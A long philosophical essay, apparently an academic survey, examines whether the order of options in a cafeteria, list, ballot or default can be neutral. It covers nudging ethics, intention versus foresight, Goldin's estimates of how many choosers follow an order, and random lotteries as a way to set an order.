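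Wojciech Sadurski replied that the right baseline is what each side could rationally expect from outsiders. Iwasa objects that rational expectations can vary with people's assumptions, even in the same circumstances. Likewise, if a shop starts to rotate its stock after keeping one brand first on the shelf for ten years, the brand's makers may feel that the shop is hindering them, while their rivals think it has only stopped helping the brand.

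Tahzib describes problems with two obvious baselines for a state. A state that had to aim at equality between religions would apparently have to even out the numbers of Christians and Muslims in Britain, which Tahzib puts at 60% and 5% of the population. A state that had to preserve the present proportions would be protecting the results of past favouritism. Both problems also arise in a cafeteria. Equal shares would require the director to raise sales of a dish that hardly anyone likes, and keeping last year's shares would preserve the effects of the order in which the dishes were displayed.

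For lists, though, Raz's conclusion seems too strong, because a list's purpose can give grounds for choosing a baseline. Equal shares are a sensible target for two brands of identical salt on a shelf, but they would be absurd in an election, where the purpose is to find out what voters want. That purpose is a reason to care about the consistent choosers, although it is less clear that the other 75 voters should count for nothing. The baseline has to come from some view of what the list is for, so people who disagree about that will disagree about which orders are neutral.

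A baseline is easier to find for defaults than for orders. Lichtenberg, in *Paternalism, Manipulation, Freedom, and the Good*, discusses an online experiment on organ donation by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. When people had to answer yes or no, 79% agreed to be donors. With donation as the default, 82% remained donors, but when people had to opt in, only 42% did. The forced choice is a natural baseline, and Lichtenberg says it is certainly more neutral than either default. A list has no such baseline because it can't be shown without an order. Lichtenberg's idea that neutrality comes in degrees still applies to lists, but the degree also depends on which baseline is chosen. In the cafeteria, buns first is the more neutral order if the baseline is equal shares, since it is off by 5 apples and the other order by 10, but the two orders are equally far from a baseline of 52.5 apples.

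### Neutral between options and neutral towards the chooser

An order can be neutral between the options without being neutral towards the person choosing. Whether it favours one option over another matters mostly to those competing to be chosen, such as the makers of two brands or the candidates in an election. A customer may object instead that the order steers her.

Rotating the order treats the options equally but leaves customers as open to influence as before. If half the customers see apples first and half see buns first, neither food has an advantage overall, but each of the 15 order-followers still takes whichever food the director happened to put first for her. Conversely, a website that puts each visitor's usual purchase at the top may suit every visitor, while a new product never gets near the top of anyone's list.

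Raz distinguishes two principles that help to define neutrality towards the chooser. The weaker one concerns people's chances of living by the ideals they already have. The stronger one also covers how likely they are to adopt one ideal rather than another. In a cafeteria, the weaker principle would require that each customer can get the dish she came for, and almost any order satisfies it if the line is short. The stronger principle would also require that the order not affect which dish she comes to want, which position effects make difficult. Sadurski considers only the weaker principle realistic for a state, and Iwasa doubts that a state can achieve even that.

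The two kinds of neutrality also matter in different situations. Customers lose nothing if a shop steers them towards one of two identical brands of salt, but the other brand's maker loses sales. In a school cafeteria that bakes its own buns and buys its own apples, perhaps nobody has a stake in which food sells, so only the students have reason to object to the order.

Being neutral between the owners can also be unfair to them. Raz borrows an example from Alan Montefiore, in which two children each ask their father for support in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, or helps both equally, the older and stronger child will win, and the younger one may find this an odd kind of neutrality. The owner of a little-known brand could likewise object to getting only as many turns at the top as a famous brand.

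### Three cases

Three examples show how a list can be neutral in one sense but not in another. In the first, a malicious director puts buns first to make her customers fat, but the dishes stand so close together that the order makes no difference. In the second, an honest director makes a single fair draw, which puts apples first for everyone. In the third, a shop lists its goods from cheapest to most expensive.

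| | Intention | Procedure | Effect | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious director | No | No | Yes, unless the baseline is equal shares | Yes, if there is a good neutral reason for the order |
| One fair draw | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cheapest first | Depends on the motive | Yes for brand names, no for prices | No, if order affects sales | Depends on the reason |

The malicious director's order harms nobody. Raz would call this *by-product neutrality*, which means affecting all parties equally for whatever reason. *Principled neutrality*, by contrast, requires doing so because the effect is equal. Although her customers have good reason to distrust her, that doesn't give them a reason to want the buns moved. If the oven turns out to be at that end of the line, the order also has a neutral justification, though that justification played no part in her decision.

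After the fair draw, 60 customers take apples, 7.5 more than if the order-followers had split evenly. The draw was neutral in effect on average, because the expected number of customers taking apples was 52.5 before the draw. Whether an equal chance makes up for the unequal result depends on what purpose a lottery serves.

The price list is the hardest to classify, because its neutrality depends on why the shop uses it. The order implies that cheaper products are better if the shop chose it because it thinks people ought to buy them, but not if the shop only wanted customers to check prices and find their way around easily. Grill (2014) argues in *Expanding the Nudge* that designers who foresee how their designs will affect behaviour can still avoid intentional nudging if they decide on other grounds, such as cost or beauty, and the foreseen effects give them no reason for or against a design.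 By that test, a shop can be neutral in intention even if it knows that "cheapest first" will sell more cheap goods.

Grill admits that such a rule would be difficult to monitor. Designers told to ignore effects on behaviour may still let those effects decide between two designs that are otherwise about equally good. To attribute an intention to a law, Kramer advises looking at its wording, what officials have said about it and the circumstances, rather than guessing at anyone's thoughts. Similar evidence might expose a shop that switched to "cheapest first" in the week it launched its own cheap brand. Customers would learn much less from it if the shop had always listed goods by price.

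## Whether an order nobody planned is neutral

Many lists are ordered without anyone considering how the order affects choices. The soup goes next to the only socket, or the newest document goes on top of the pile. When the NBER still listed its working papers by serial number, the first paper gained extra citations, but nobody had chosen the order for that purpose. Several critics of nudging think this neutral intention matters more than whether an order changes what people choose.

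### Influence with and without a will behind it

Hausman and Welch object to nudging on grounds of autonomy, meaning people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. In the extracts that Collins reproduces, they accept that a nudge leaves people practically as free as before to choose any option, but they object that a nudged person's actions partly reflect the planner's tactics. They compare a seat belt law with an imaginary government that flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for anyone to notice. The reluctant driver knows what the law demands and decides to comply, but the viewer doesn't know that anyone is influencing him. Hausman and Welch think the message may be the greater threat to liberty, broadly understood, although only the law punishes anyone.

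An accidental layout can affect a customer's lunch as much as a planned one, and she may be just as unaware of it, but nobody is using it to get her to do anything. The philosopher J. S. Blumenthal-Barby, whom Douglas quotes in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, illustrates the difference with slavery. Slavery is terrible both because the slave can't govern himself and because somebody else governs him. A hermit on a barren island may have fewer options than some slaves, but he has no master. A cafeteria is very different from slavery, so the example supports only the general point that the source of an influence can matter as well as its strength.

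Grüne-Yanoff gives the objection a political form, using Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which Schmidt (2017) explains in *The Power to Nudge*. On this theory, a person is unfree if someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere in her choices, where "uncontrolled" means that she doesn't control it, even if they never use it. Grüne-Yanoff argues that a mandate to nudge gives a government more of this power, so the mandate alone makes citizens less free. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff, in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond*, likewise reserve the word "nudge" for interventions that aim to steer people, so an accidental order is not a nudge.

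Drawing on Kant, Mark White argues in *Behavioral Law and Economics* that planners who steer people replace those people's ends with their own, and so fail to respect their dignity and autonomy, however kind the planners may be. He also doubts that planners can know what is in people's interests. An Independent Institute review of his book *The Manipulation of Choice* recounts his example of an exercise enthusiast who visits a doughnut shop every morning. She may go because it reminds her of childhood, she is too lazy to make breakfast, or she has a crush on the cashier. An official who decides that she would be better off without the doughnut is guessing. In *The richness of personal interests*, White (2013) maintains that only we can know when our choices are bad for our own interests. The reviewer finds his position too strong, since people do ask friends to take their car keys if they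 get drunk.

Ivanković and Moles cite White for the idea that a planner might prefer a more "natural" ordering. Starters, main courses and desserts have a natural order, the one people eat them in, and a planner could adopt it without any view about what her customers should eat. But she can't use it to decide whether to put the fish before the beef. People may also call an order natural only because they are used to it. Sweets beside the till look natural to anyone who grew up with supermarkets, though shops put them there to sell more of them.

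### Orders chosen for cost or looks

By Grill's test, a planner who chooses an order only for its cost or looks is also neutral in intention. Grill imagines a city that designs a park only to get the most beauty for its money. It might end up with a Zen garden that encourages meditation or open lawns that encourage football. Grill expects critics of nudging not to object to either. Douglas gives a similar example of cafeteria staff who arrange the shelves to save time on restocking and happen to put bottled water at eye level.

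To tell a side effect from an aim, we can ask what the planner would do if the effect disappeared. Staff who put the water where it is to save time would leave it there, but staff who wanted to sell water would no longer have a reason to. The answer may be hard to find when a planner has several motives. Another of Grill's designers groups the park benches so that they slightly face each other, because she thinks the neighbours are lonely. The arrangement also looks good and costs no more than a straight row, so nobody could tell her motive from the benches.

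### Grill's argument from non-neutrality

Grill therefore concedes that planners can avoid intended influence, sometimes quite easily, but he denies that an unintended layout is morally neutral. He starts with cases in which influencing people through their surroundings seems harmless, such as choosing the power station warning sign most likely to make people careful, or choosing yellow bins for a park because they will reduce littering. If intended nudges are wrong and unintended ones are not, something other than the intention to influence behaviour must explain the difference, and Grill doesn't find a convincing candidate. He concludes that if a planner can change a layout at no cost, leaving it as it is requires justification just as changing it does.

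This doesn't mean that she should always change it. Regular customers may expect to find the soup in its usual place, and a new layout may bring risks. But these are reasons to weigh, and they can also favour change. Grill grants that untouched wilderness may have a special quality because nobody made it to influence us, and that the same may be true of towns built for other people and not yet adapted to tourists. He would not extend this exception to a cafeteria, because it exists for its customers.

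Grill's examples are less helpful than they look. Hausman and Welch don't object to rational persuasion, even though it is also intended to influence people. A warning sign persuades by giving passers-by a reason to keep out, whereas putting apples at the front of the line gives nobody a reason to eat them. The yellow bins are a better example, because their colour is not a reason to stop littering. But most people carrying rubbish probably want a bin already, and the colour helps them find one. The director can't assume that someone hesitating between an apple and a bun already wants the apple.

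Part of Grill's conclusion holds despite this objection. Suppose a previous director left the hot soup where small children can reach it. A new director who knows this, and could move the soup without any drawback, can't justify leaving it there by saying that it was there when she arrived. Grill's claim that leaving an arrangement and changing it need the *same* justification is harder to establish. If steering people is even slightly wrong, there is a moral reason against rearranging the food to steer them that doesn't apply to leaving it alone.

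### Carolyn, Bill and James

Ivanković and Moles try to show that this extra drawback disappears, or nearly disappears, when the planner knows enough. They distinguish control over an environment, which anyone allowed to move the trays has, from control over its effects, which also requires being able to predict what moving the trays will do. They think people who complain of manipulation are worried about control over effects.

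In Ivanković and Moles's version of the cafeteria, Carolyn manages a single branch and can predict the effects of every available arrangement, including the existing one. A customer who has read about healthy layouts accuses her of manipulating him. She replies that she had to have some arrangement and knew roughly what each would do. Ivanković and Moles accept this defence. Carolyn is still responsible for the effects she chose, but not for choosing among known effects, which she could not avoid.

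Naïve Bill has spent a week at "Heuristics School" and can predict the effect of only one arrangement. If he tries it in his cafeteria, the same customer can legitimately complain, because Bill could have used an arrangement whose effects he didn't know.

The third manager, James, arrives after Carolyn has lost her job because of the customer's protest. By then, a few staff who don't understand its effects have accidentally recreated her layout almost exactly. James, who is as expert as Carolyn, sees what the layout will do and happily leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles see no moral difference between creating the layout and knowingly leaving it in place, so they think any complaint the customer has against one manager applies equally to the other.

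They conclude that reliable prediction removes most of the moral difference between arranging a layout and leaving it alone, and between intending an effect and foreseeing it, but that it doesn't settle what Carolyn should aim for. They think the argument is even stronger for a new building, where she has no existing layout to leave alone and must create one.

This requires less knowledge than it may seem to. Carolyn needs a good record of predicting which option will gain most and which will lose most, and she may sometimes be wrong. She only has to predict what customers will do as a group, just as a casino's designer can expect most gamblers to leave with less money without knowing who will stay at the roulette table. Where there are few options, someone with no general expertise may know enough. Ivanković and Moles imagine, for example, a prison warden who has only red and green paint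 for the walls and good evidence that red makes inmates more aggressive and green calms them.

Even so, real managers may often fall short. A manager who saw results from only one of the two Cambridge colleges might have thought she was like Carolyn when she was more like Bill.

### Does foreseeing an effect amount to intending it?

Hausman and Welch write that when shaping choices "is not avoidable, then it must be permissible", so they can accept that Carolyn may choose some layout. The disagreement is about whether she shapes people's choices, in the sense Hausman and Welch object to, if she knows the layout's effects when she chooses it, or only if she chooses it because of them.

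One of Ivanković and Moles's two reasons for treating foresight like intention is a set of experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, in which people often judged a harm that someone merely foresaw to be intentional. But Ivanković and Moles acknowledge that people usually didn't say the same of foreseen benefits. This difference makes it awkward to apply the findings to neutrality. If James inherits a layout that sells buns, people may say that he intentionally made his customers fatter. If he inherits one that sells apples, they may not say that he intentionally made them healthier, although he did equally little in both cases. Whether his order was neutral in intention would then depend on whether buns are bad for people, which is the kind of judgment a neutral planner is trying to avoid.

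Blumenthal-Barby writes that once planners understand how a layout affects choices, "intentionality is forced, in a sense". They do have to choose knowing the effects, but the effects don't have to be their reason for choosing. The staff who restock the shelves may learn that water sells better at eye level and still care only about saving time. If the effect on sales were reversed, they would leave the bottles where they are, whereas Carolyn might rearrange the whole line.

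So foresight isn't the same as intention. Ivanković and Moles could grant this, since they claim only that the difference matters little to what a planner may do. They discuss a manager who can prominently display food with added iron, which would benefit most customers but could badly harm those with haemochromatosis, a condition in which iron builds up and damages the organs. A manager who knows this is accountable for the harm even if she had some other reason for the placement. That seems right, but it shows only that planners have to justify serious harms they foresee, not that a customer who bought water because of the restocking schedule has been subject to anyone's will.

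A similar question remains open in the case of James, because we aren't told what he would have done with a different layout. Schmidt points out that a rider whose horse is already going the right way can do nothing and still be in control, because she would pull on the reins if it turned. If James would have rearranged a layout that sold buns, he controls the customers' lunches in this way, and they have the same complaint against him as against Carolyn. But if he would have left any safe layout alone, what customers eat doesn't depend on his opinion of buns, and Hausman and Welch can reasonably say that he has imposed nothing on them.

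On Grüne-Yanoff's republican view, it makes no difference which of these is true. James has the power to rearrange the food whether he uses it or not, so leaving an accidental order in place doesn't make his customers any freer. To be freer, they would need some control over his power. Schmidt proposes making government nudging transparent and democratically controlled, and argues that such nudging could also limit what companies do in secret. If that is right, an order that customers have openly agreed to may be less objectionable than an accidental one that the manager can quietly change.

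### Ignorance as a defence

Strangely, the customer's complaint against Bill would disappear if Bill stayed at Heuristics School until he could predict the effects of every layout. Ivanković and Moles treat Bridget, who can predict the effects of several layouts but not all, the same way as Bill. Suppose a manager has tested nine of the ten layouts available to her. If she uses the best of them, the customer can complain. If she tests the tenth first, the customer can't, even if she then uses the same layout. It is hard to see what the customer gains from the last test. Ivanković and Moles add that as Bridget learns to predict the effects of more layouts, she can do more good, so the objection to her taking control carries less weight. That is sensible, but it suggests a gradual change rather than a threshold.

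Managers might also try to avoid blame by not finding out how an order affects customers. Ivanković and Moles consider keeping behavioural experts out of these jobs, but reply that this will become harder as the knowledge spreads. It would also deprive customers of any good the experts could do, and leave some customers to firms that exploit their weaknesses. Deliberate ignorance is a poor excuse at least where safety is concerned, as when a manager refuses to ask whom the iron might harm.

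In other cases, ignorance is respectable. Examiners often mark scripts without seeing the names, so that they can't favour students they like. Nobody thinks an examiner should look up the names to take full responsibility for her marks, because the names are none of her business. A manager might likewise think her customers' diets are none of her business. This is more convincing from the owner of a food hall who rents out stalls than from a school dietitian, whose job is to care what the children eat.

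Unlike the examiner, a manager who has learned what her layout does can't unlearn it. Anyone at the NBER who kept the serial-number order after seeing the citation figures would have done so knowing its effect. A lottery would let a planner set an order without using what she knows, though Grill calls the idea silly and Ivanković and Moles are unsure what a randomised cafeteria would look like.

### Using known effects and ignoring them

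Suppose two managers each know that 15 of their customers are order-followers. Both put apples first, one for her customers' health and the other because the apples are delivered to that end of the room. In each cafeteria, those 15 people eat an apple because of the order. Hausman and Welch would still see a difference in the managers' aims and attitudes. They similarly say that trying to convince people differs from trying to exploit their inattention, even though a speaker may succeed because of a soft smile rather than a sound argument.

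Intention also makes a practical difference when customers change their behaviour. Ivanković and Moles have Carolyn promote a vegan dish in a town of meat-eaters. She realises that customers may notice if she gives it the most prominent place and may choose something else in protest, so she gives it the second most prominent place. If customers learn to walk past the apples, a manager who cares only about deliveries won't move the apples to catch them again, whereas Carolyn may change her layout whenever her customers learn to resist it. This seems a good reason to care about intention even when two orders have the same effect today.

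### From the shelf to the air

Douglas tests a related defence of nudging, which he calls the Mere Substitution Defence. It holds that a typical nudge wrongs nobody because it only replaces existing influences with others of the same kind. For example, if nobody deliberately placed one food at eye level, another would be there by accident.

He then imagines staff who spray a safe drug into a cafeteria's air to give customers a mild desire for vegetable flavours. Many people would object, even though chemistry already influenced what customers wanted, since salty food makes people thirsty and the hormones of early pregnancy can cause cravings. The spray replaces accidental chemical influences with intended ones, just as a nudge replaces an accidental arrangement of food with an intended one. If the change from accident to intention doesn't matter when staff arrange food, it isn't obvious why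 it should matter when they spray the drug.

The natural reply is that the spray interferes with people's bodies. Douglas answers that the right to bodily integrity probably rests on a deeper right to control one's own person, which critics say nudges infringe. The spray could also be mild, publicly known and easy to avoid, features often cited in defence of nudging. He leaves defenders of nudging four options: accept the spray, admit that some typical nudges wrong people, find a morally relevant difference, or insist without argument that there is one.

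The spray is also a problem for Ivanković and Moles's argument, which relies on prediction rather than on similar kinds of influence. Suppose a manager can predict what her customers will eat with the spray and without it. By the same reasoning, she would earn no credit for not spraying, and only the merits of the two outcomes would count. Most people would still think she shouldn't spray.

Ivanković and Moles could reply that a cafeteria must have its food in some order but doesn't need a drug in its air. This reply works well for a new cafeteria, where somebody has to decide where the dishes go, but less well for James, who found the dishes in place and could leave them there, just as the other manager could leave the air as it was. An inherited order may therefore have a slight moral advantage over one rearranged to steer people, though a known danger to customers would easily outweigh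 it, and perhaps so would back pain among staff who have to reach the bottom shelf.

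## Whether people have a choice that order does not affect

A cafeteria director could try to be neutral in effect by giving customers what they would choose on their own. But Sunstein and Thaler write that if the arrangement of the food significantly affects what customers take, then the customers' true preferences "do not formally exist".

In an April 2003 draft, Sunstein and Thaler wrote that in some domains people's preferences "do not predate" the planner's choices. In the published article, they wrote only that those choices influence the preferences, although both versions include the remark about preferences that do not exist.

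Researchers asked people what they would pay to reduce their annual risk of dying on the road. They showed some people £25 first and others £75, then adjusted the figure to find the least and the most that each person might pay. For a reduction of 4 in 100,000, the maximum was £149 among those who started at £25, while the minimum was £232 among those who started at £75. It is hard to believe that these people had a price in mind beforehand. Customers choosing lunch may be more likely to have a preference already, because most have eaten lunch before, whereas few people have ever had to put a price on a small change in risk.

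Sunstein and Thaler list other reasons why presentation might matter. People may take a default as advice, they may not bother to change it, or they may value something more because it is already theirs. They say it doesn't greatly matter for their purposes which explanation is right, since presentation affects choices under all of them. But the explanation matters a lot to a director who wants to give people what they would choose anyway. A customer who would rather have the soup but can't be bothered to walk to it has a preference that the director could in principle discover.

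An effect of order on the total also does not establish the claim for every individual. In the earlier example of apples and buns, 85 of 100 customers take the same thing in either order. Sunstein and Thaler accept in the draft that a majority may sometimes choose the same way whatever the starting point, and that hot asparagus pie would not suit most customers. One person can also have settled preferences about some options but not others. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, imagines a long-standing vegetarian who will not order steak. But she may form her ranking of unfamiliar vegetarian dishes at a Chinese restaurant as she reads the menu, and a different font might have led to a different ranking.

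### Counting the people whom order affects

The law professor Jacob Goldin has a way to estimate how many people have a stable choice without watching anyone choose twice. In *Which Way To Nudge?* (2015), he calls a feature of a decision a *frame* if it changes what some people choose but does not affect which option they prefer. Suppose Bob chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season is a frame if he would enjoy hot chocolate more all year round, but not if he enjoys each more in its season. The order of two dishes normally counts as a frame, because soup tastes the same whether it comes first or second.

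Suppose a cafeteria offers two dishes, A and B, and the director randomly picks which comes first each day. When A is first, 70% of customers choose it, compared with 45% when B is first. Suppose also that nobody avoids a dish because it comes first. Then anyone who takes A when B is first would also take A when A is first, so 45% of customers always choose A. By the same reasoning, the 30% who take B when A is first always choose B. The remaining 25% are order-followers, who take whichever dish comes first.

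| | Share of customers | Choice with A first | Choice with B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 45% | A | A |
| Always choose B | 30% | B | B |
| Order-followers | 25% | A | B |

The consistent choosers make up 75% of customers, so the remark about preferences that do not exist could apply to at most a quarter of them all. Of the consistent choosers, 60% (45 of 75) prefer A. In general, if A's share is a₁ when it comes first and a₂ when it comes second, the proportion of consistent choosers who prefer A is a₂ / (a₂ + 1 − a₁).

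The order-followers' preferences are unknown, so the share of all customers who prefer A could be anywhere from 45%, if none of the order-followers prefer it, to 70%, if all of them do. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that the true share must lie in this range and that narrowing the range requires further assumptions.

The calculation already assumes that the two orders reach similar customers, which they would not if A came first only at weekends. It also assumes that people who choose the same option in either order prefer that option. Someone could choose cake in either order and still be mistaken, because they would have been better off without it.

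Contrarians, who take whichever dish comes second, would be a bigger problem. With the same sales figures, each percentage point of contrarians means one point fewer who always choose A, one point fewer who always choose B, and one point more who follow the order. The figures allow at most 30% contrarians, in which case 15% always choose A, nobody always chooses B, and 55% follow the order. The share of customers who prefer A could then be anything from 15% to 100%.

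If some people are contrarians, an option can win in both orders without a majority preferring it. If 80% choose A when it is first and 60% when it is second, as few as 40% might prefer it. That would require a fifth of people to avoid whatever comes first, which seems unlikely among customers choosing lunch but more plausible among voters who have just read a warning that the first candidate gets extra votes.

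### Choosing an order for the people it affects

Goldin argues that a planner who wants as many people as possible to get what they prefer should consider only the order-followers, since consistent choosers get the same dish whatever the order. He leaves out how strongly people feel, and accepts that consistent choosers matter too if the order causes them real trouble.

Suppose 10 of the 25 order-followers prefer A and 15 prefer B. Then 55 of the 100 customers prefer A, as do most of the consistent choosers. B should still go first, because 15 order-followers then get the option they prefer, rather than 10.

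This is a problem for two rules of thumb that Sunstein and Thaler suggest. One is to pick the arrangement that the fewest people reject. With A first, 30% of customers take the other dish, and with B first, 45% do, so the rule puts A first. Everyone who rejects the first dish is a consistent chooser, so the rule would put A first even if all 25 order-followers preferred B. Adding contrarians doesn't change this, because they reject the first dish in both orders.

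Sunstein and Thaler illustrate the rule of thumb with organ donation. Suppose 10% of drivers opt out when the state presumes consent, and 30% opt in when it doesn't. Sunstein and Thaler would then favor presuming consent, because more people are "sufficiently satisfied to leave it in place". By Goldin's method, only 40% of these drivers have a stable choice, and the other 60% would accept either default. The rule of thumb therefore sets the default for the 60% according to what the 40% choose.

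The other rule is to follow the majority. It gives no answer in the example because most customers take A when A is first and B when B is first, a circularity Sunstein and Thaler acknowledge. If most customers take the same dish in both orders, the rule selects the same dish as counting rejections would, and it also leaves out the order-followers' preferences.

Economists have more often looked for a *revelatory frame*, a setting in which people choose what they really prefer. A sandwich shop might take its apples and oranges off the counter and ask each customer which she wants. Even if everyone answers correctly, the total can be misleading. In one of Goldin's examples, two-thirds of customers choose the same fruit regardless of the display, and 70% of them prefer apples. Only 40% of the other customers prefer apples. Asking everyone would show a 60% majority for apples, although most of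 the customers affected by the display would be better off with oranges.

Goldin's first proposal is to subtract the consistent choosers from this total. Suppose 55% of the cafeteria's customers choose A when the director asks them away from the counter. Subtracting the 45% who always choose A leaves 10%, who must be among the 25% who follow the order. So 10 out of 25, or 40%, of order-followers prefer A, and B should go first.

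A small error can reverse this result. If 60% of customers really prefer A, then so do 60% of the order-followers, and A should go first. An error of five points is plausible, since the director has to name one dish before the other when she asks. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that when order affects choices, there is often little reason to believe that any observed setting reveals everyone's preferences.

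His second proposal doesn't need such a setting. The planner sorts people into groups, works out what the consistent choosers in each group prefer, and assumes that the other members have the same preferences on average. In Goldin's invented example, 70% of employees join a pension plan when enrolment is automatic and 40% join when it isn't. Among graduates, 90% are consistent, and 62% of those prefer to join. Among non-graduates, only 40% are consistent, and 40% of those prefer to join. Non-graduates make up four-fifths of the employees who follow the default, so an estimated 44% or so of those employees prefer to join (0.2 × 62% + 0.8 × 40%). The employer should therefore not enrol people automatically, although it would under the rule of fewest rejections.

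Finding the right groups is difficult. Regular customers may ignore the order of the food while newcomers follow it, so a director could compare people who have visited equally often. But even among them, someone who hates a dish will skip it wherever it is placed, while someone who hardly minds what she eats will take whatever comes first. The director can't tell from age or education how much a customer cares about her lunch. Goldin and Reck recognise this problem. In their data on a real pension plan, employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer enrolment, which suggests that the two kinds of chooser can differ a good deal.

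Goldin and Reck also propose distracting some people at random, for instance by making them memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. If the distraction makes more people follow the order without changing what they like, a planner can work out the preferences of people who follow the order only when distracted. She would still have to make an assumption about the preferences of people who follow it even without distraction.

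### Whether order-followers have preferences at all

These methods assume that each order-follower prefers one dish and chooses the other by mistake when it comes first. Hausman thinks economists who look for such "purified" preferences, the ones people would have if they reasoned without error, are often inventing them. He draws on Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, who accuse these economists of imagining a perfectly rational agent trapped inside every fallible person.

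Some mistakes are easy to identify. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks poisoned wine because she doesn't know about the poison, and nobody has to guess what she would have wanted. Hausman contrasts her with a borderline diabetic who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse on Tuesday, knowing what is in it, and regrets it on Wednesday. A policymaker who calls Wednesday's preference her true one is making a presumptuous guess. A customer who takes the first of two soups may be an even harder case, because she needn't have had a false belief beforehand or any regret afterwards.

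Goldin and Reck say that for anyone who thinks order-followers lack preferences worth counting, the analysis ends with the consistent choosers, 60% of whom prefer A. The range from 45% to 70% then no longer represents missing information. Goldin suggests that a corporation might want to count only shareholders whose votes don't depend on the order of the candidates, though he leaves open whether that would be legal.

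Neither view seems right about every order-follower. A customer who grabs the first sandwich in a hurry and then sees her favourite further along already had a preference, but the order led her to miss the sandwich she wanted. A customer who has never tried either of two stews may have had no preference until she picked one. Both contribute to the gap between 70% and 45% in the same way. The director might learn something by offering free exchanges at the till, since the first customer would probably swap. But people tend to value things more once they have them, so keeping a dish wouldn't prove that a customer had wanted it from the start.

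The explanation also affects what a planner should do. For defaults, Goldin and Reck find in *Optimal defaults with normative ambiguity* that the best policy can be either to minimise opt-outs or to make people choose actively, depending on whether the effect reflects a real preference or a mistake. If customers take the first dish because they really want to avoid the walk, the case for the rule of fewest rejections is stronger than Goldin's original argument suggests.

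### "As judged by themselves"

*Nudge* proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) defends this test against Sugden in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*. The test works well for people who already know what they want, such as a heart patient who welcomes text messages reminding him to take his medicine. Sunstein thinks it also works for people who struggle with self-control. When he surveyed about 200 people online, 70% said they had a self-control problem.

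The test is less useful when the nudge creates the preference. Sunstein imagines a patient, Thomas, whose doctor advises an operation and stresses what he could lose without it. Thomas agrees. In a parallel world, the doctor advises against the operation, stresses what he could lose by having it, and Thomas agrees with that too. Sunstein concedes that the test can't show which advice the doctor should give. The planner may have to ask directly which outcome is better for people, or look at what informed people pick when they choose actively.

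Sunstein replies that the test still rules some options out. In another of his examples, Gretchen starts eating salad because her employer's cafeteria has made it more prominent, and she likes it. If she didn't like it, the new display would fail the test. The test is therefore a useful check on a director tempted to put peanut butter soup first, but it does not determine whether she should start with A or B if the order-followers would be happy with either.

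Hausman objects that if people would be equally satisfied whichever way somebody nudged them, their satisfaction is no evidence that the nudge did them good. He would rely instead on rules of thumb about what is good for most people: fruit is healthier than mousse, health is good, and mousse has no other generally important benefit. The last claim is doubtful, since people eat mousse because it is delicious. Hausman considers such rules a poor basis for coercion but good enough for deciding where to put the fruit.

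A director who follows these rules is no longer neutral in justification, and they give her no help with two equally healthy soups.

### Neutrality for consistent choosers and order-followers

Any order is neutral in effect for consistent choosers, because they pick the same option whatever the order. When an order-follower had no preference before reaching the counter, the director can't use prior preference as a baseline. The director has to choose another baseline, such as equal shares, and justify it on other grounds.

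Order-followers who do have preferences are the hardest case, because they may disagree with each other. Suppose again that 10 of them prefer A and 15 prefer B, so that 55 customers in 100 prefer A. A sells 70 portions when it comes first and 45 when it comes second, so neither order matches customers' preferences. The director could bring A's average sales to 55 by putting it first on 40% of days, since 45 + 0.4 × 25 = 55. But only 10 order-followers would get the dish they prefer on those days, compared with 15 on the others, for an average of 13. If she put B first every day, 15 would get the dish they prefer, but A would sell 10 portions fewer than the neutral figure of 55.

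## What a random order equalises

A director who doesn't know what her order-followers want could leave the order to chance. Stone (2008) recounts in *On Fair Lotteries* that James Watson and Francis Crick tossed a coin to decide whether their DNA paper in *Nature* would be by "Watson and Crick" or "Crick and Watson". People have said the names in the winning order ever since, but Crick couldn't complain that anybody had decided he should come second.

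A uniform random order is the only rule that treats options alike without using any of their features. Philosophers have given several reasons why a planner should want such a rule.

### What a lottery is good for

One reason is T. M. Wilkinson's point that a random layout puts nobody under anyone else's control. In an article on nudging, Wilkinson explains that manipulation requires somebody who wants to control another person's beliefs or actions in an underhand way. A government that gives buyers a cooling-off period may want them to be free to change their minds without wanting them to do so. It then isn't manipulating them, even if many return the goods. Similarly, a director who tosses a coin isn't trying to get anyone to eat a particular food.

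The philosopher Gabriel De Marco's cafeteria examples show how little this changes for the customer. In one cafeteria, staff put salad at eye level to encourage healthy eating. In another, a manager who has never heard that placement matters tosses a coin, and the salad ends up in the same spot. A third manager knows about the effect but doesn't care what anyone eats, and also tosses a coin. The shelves are identical, so presumably the salad sells equally well. De Marco distinguishes resisting an influence from resisting somebody's attempt to influence you. A customer who takes the pudding resists the influence in all three cafeterias, but only in the first does she also resist an attempt to influence her. Tossing a coin therefore meets Hausman and Welch's objection, which is to the attempt, but it doesn't help a customer who just doesn't want to miss a dish she would have liked better.

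The director also has to accept the result. If she secretly tosses a second time when buns win the first toss, apples have a ¾ chance of coming first instead of ½. The baker can't detect this by looking at the counter. *Lotteries, Justice and Probability* (Stone, 2009) argues that fair treatment shows only in the intentions of whoever makes the allocation. That is a good reason to hold the draw in public.

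A second reason is fairness. The philosopher John Broome holds that when people have equal claims to something they can't divide, a lottery is fair because it gives them equal chances. If the claims were unequal, he would weight the chances, but that matters more for rankings by merit. The makers of the dishes may have such claims, and so may candidates and authors. In a school cafeteria that makes all its own food, nobody has a claim to first place, so this argument gives the director no reason to hold a lottery.

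Stone (2010), in *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, thinks that the usual arguments for lotteries all rely on what he calls their *sanitizing effect*, which lets people decide without using any reasons, good or bad. He recommends a lottery when the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good ones, according to a review of his book *The Luck of the Draw* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. If a lottery decides which dish goes first, it keeps out a bad reason, such as a supplier's bribe, but also what may be a good one, such as an expert's knowledge of nutrition.

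Lotteries also affect how people behave beforehand. Elster observes in *Taming Chance* (1987) that officials can't play favourites when chance decides, and that people have little reason to bribe them. But nobody works to qualify for a position assigned at random. A baker can't earn first place on the counter by baking better buns, but he still has a reason to bake them well because some customers will look for good buns wherever they are.

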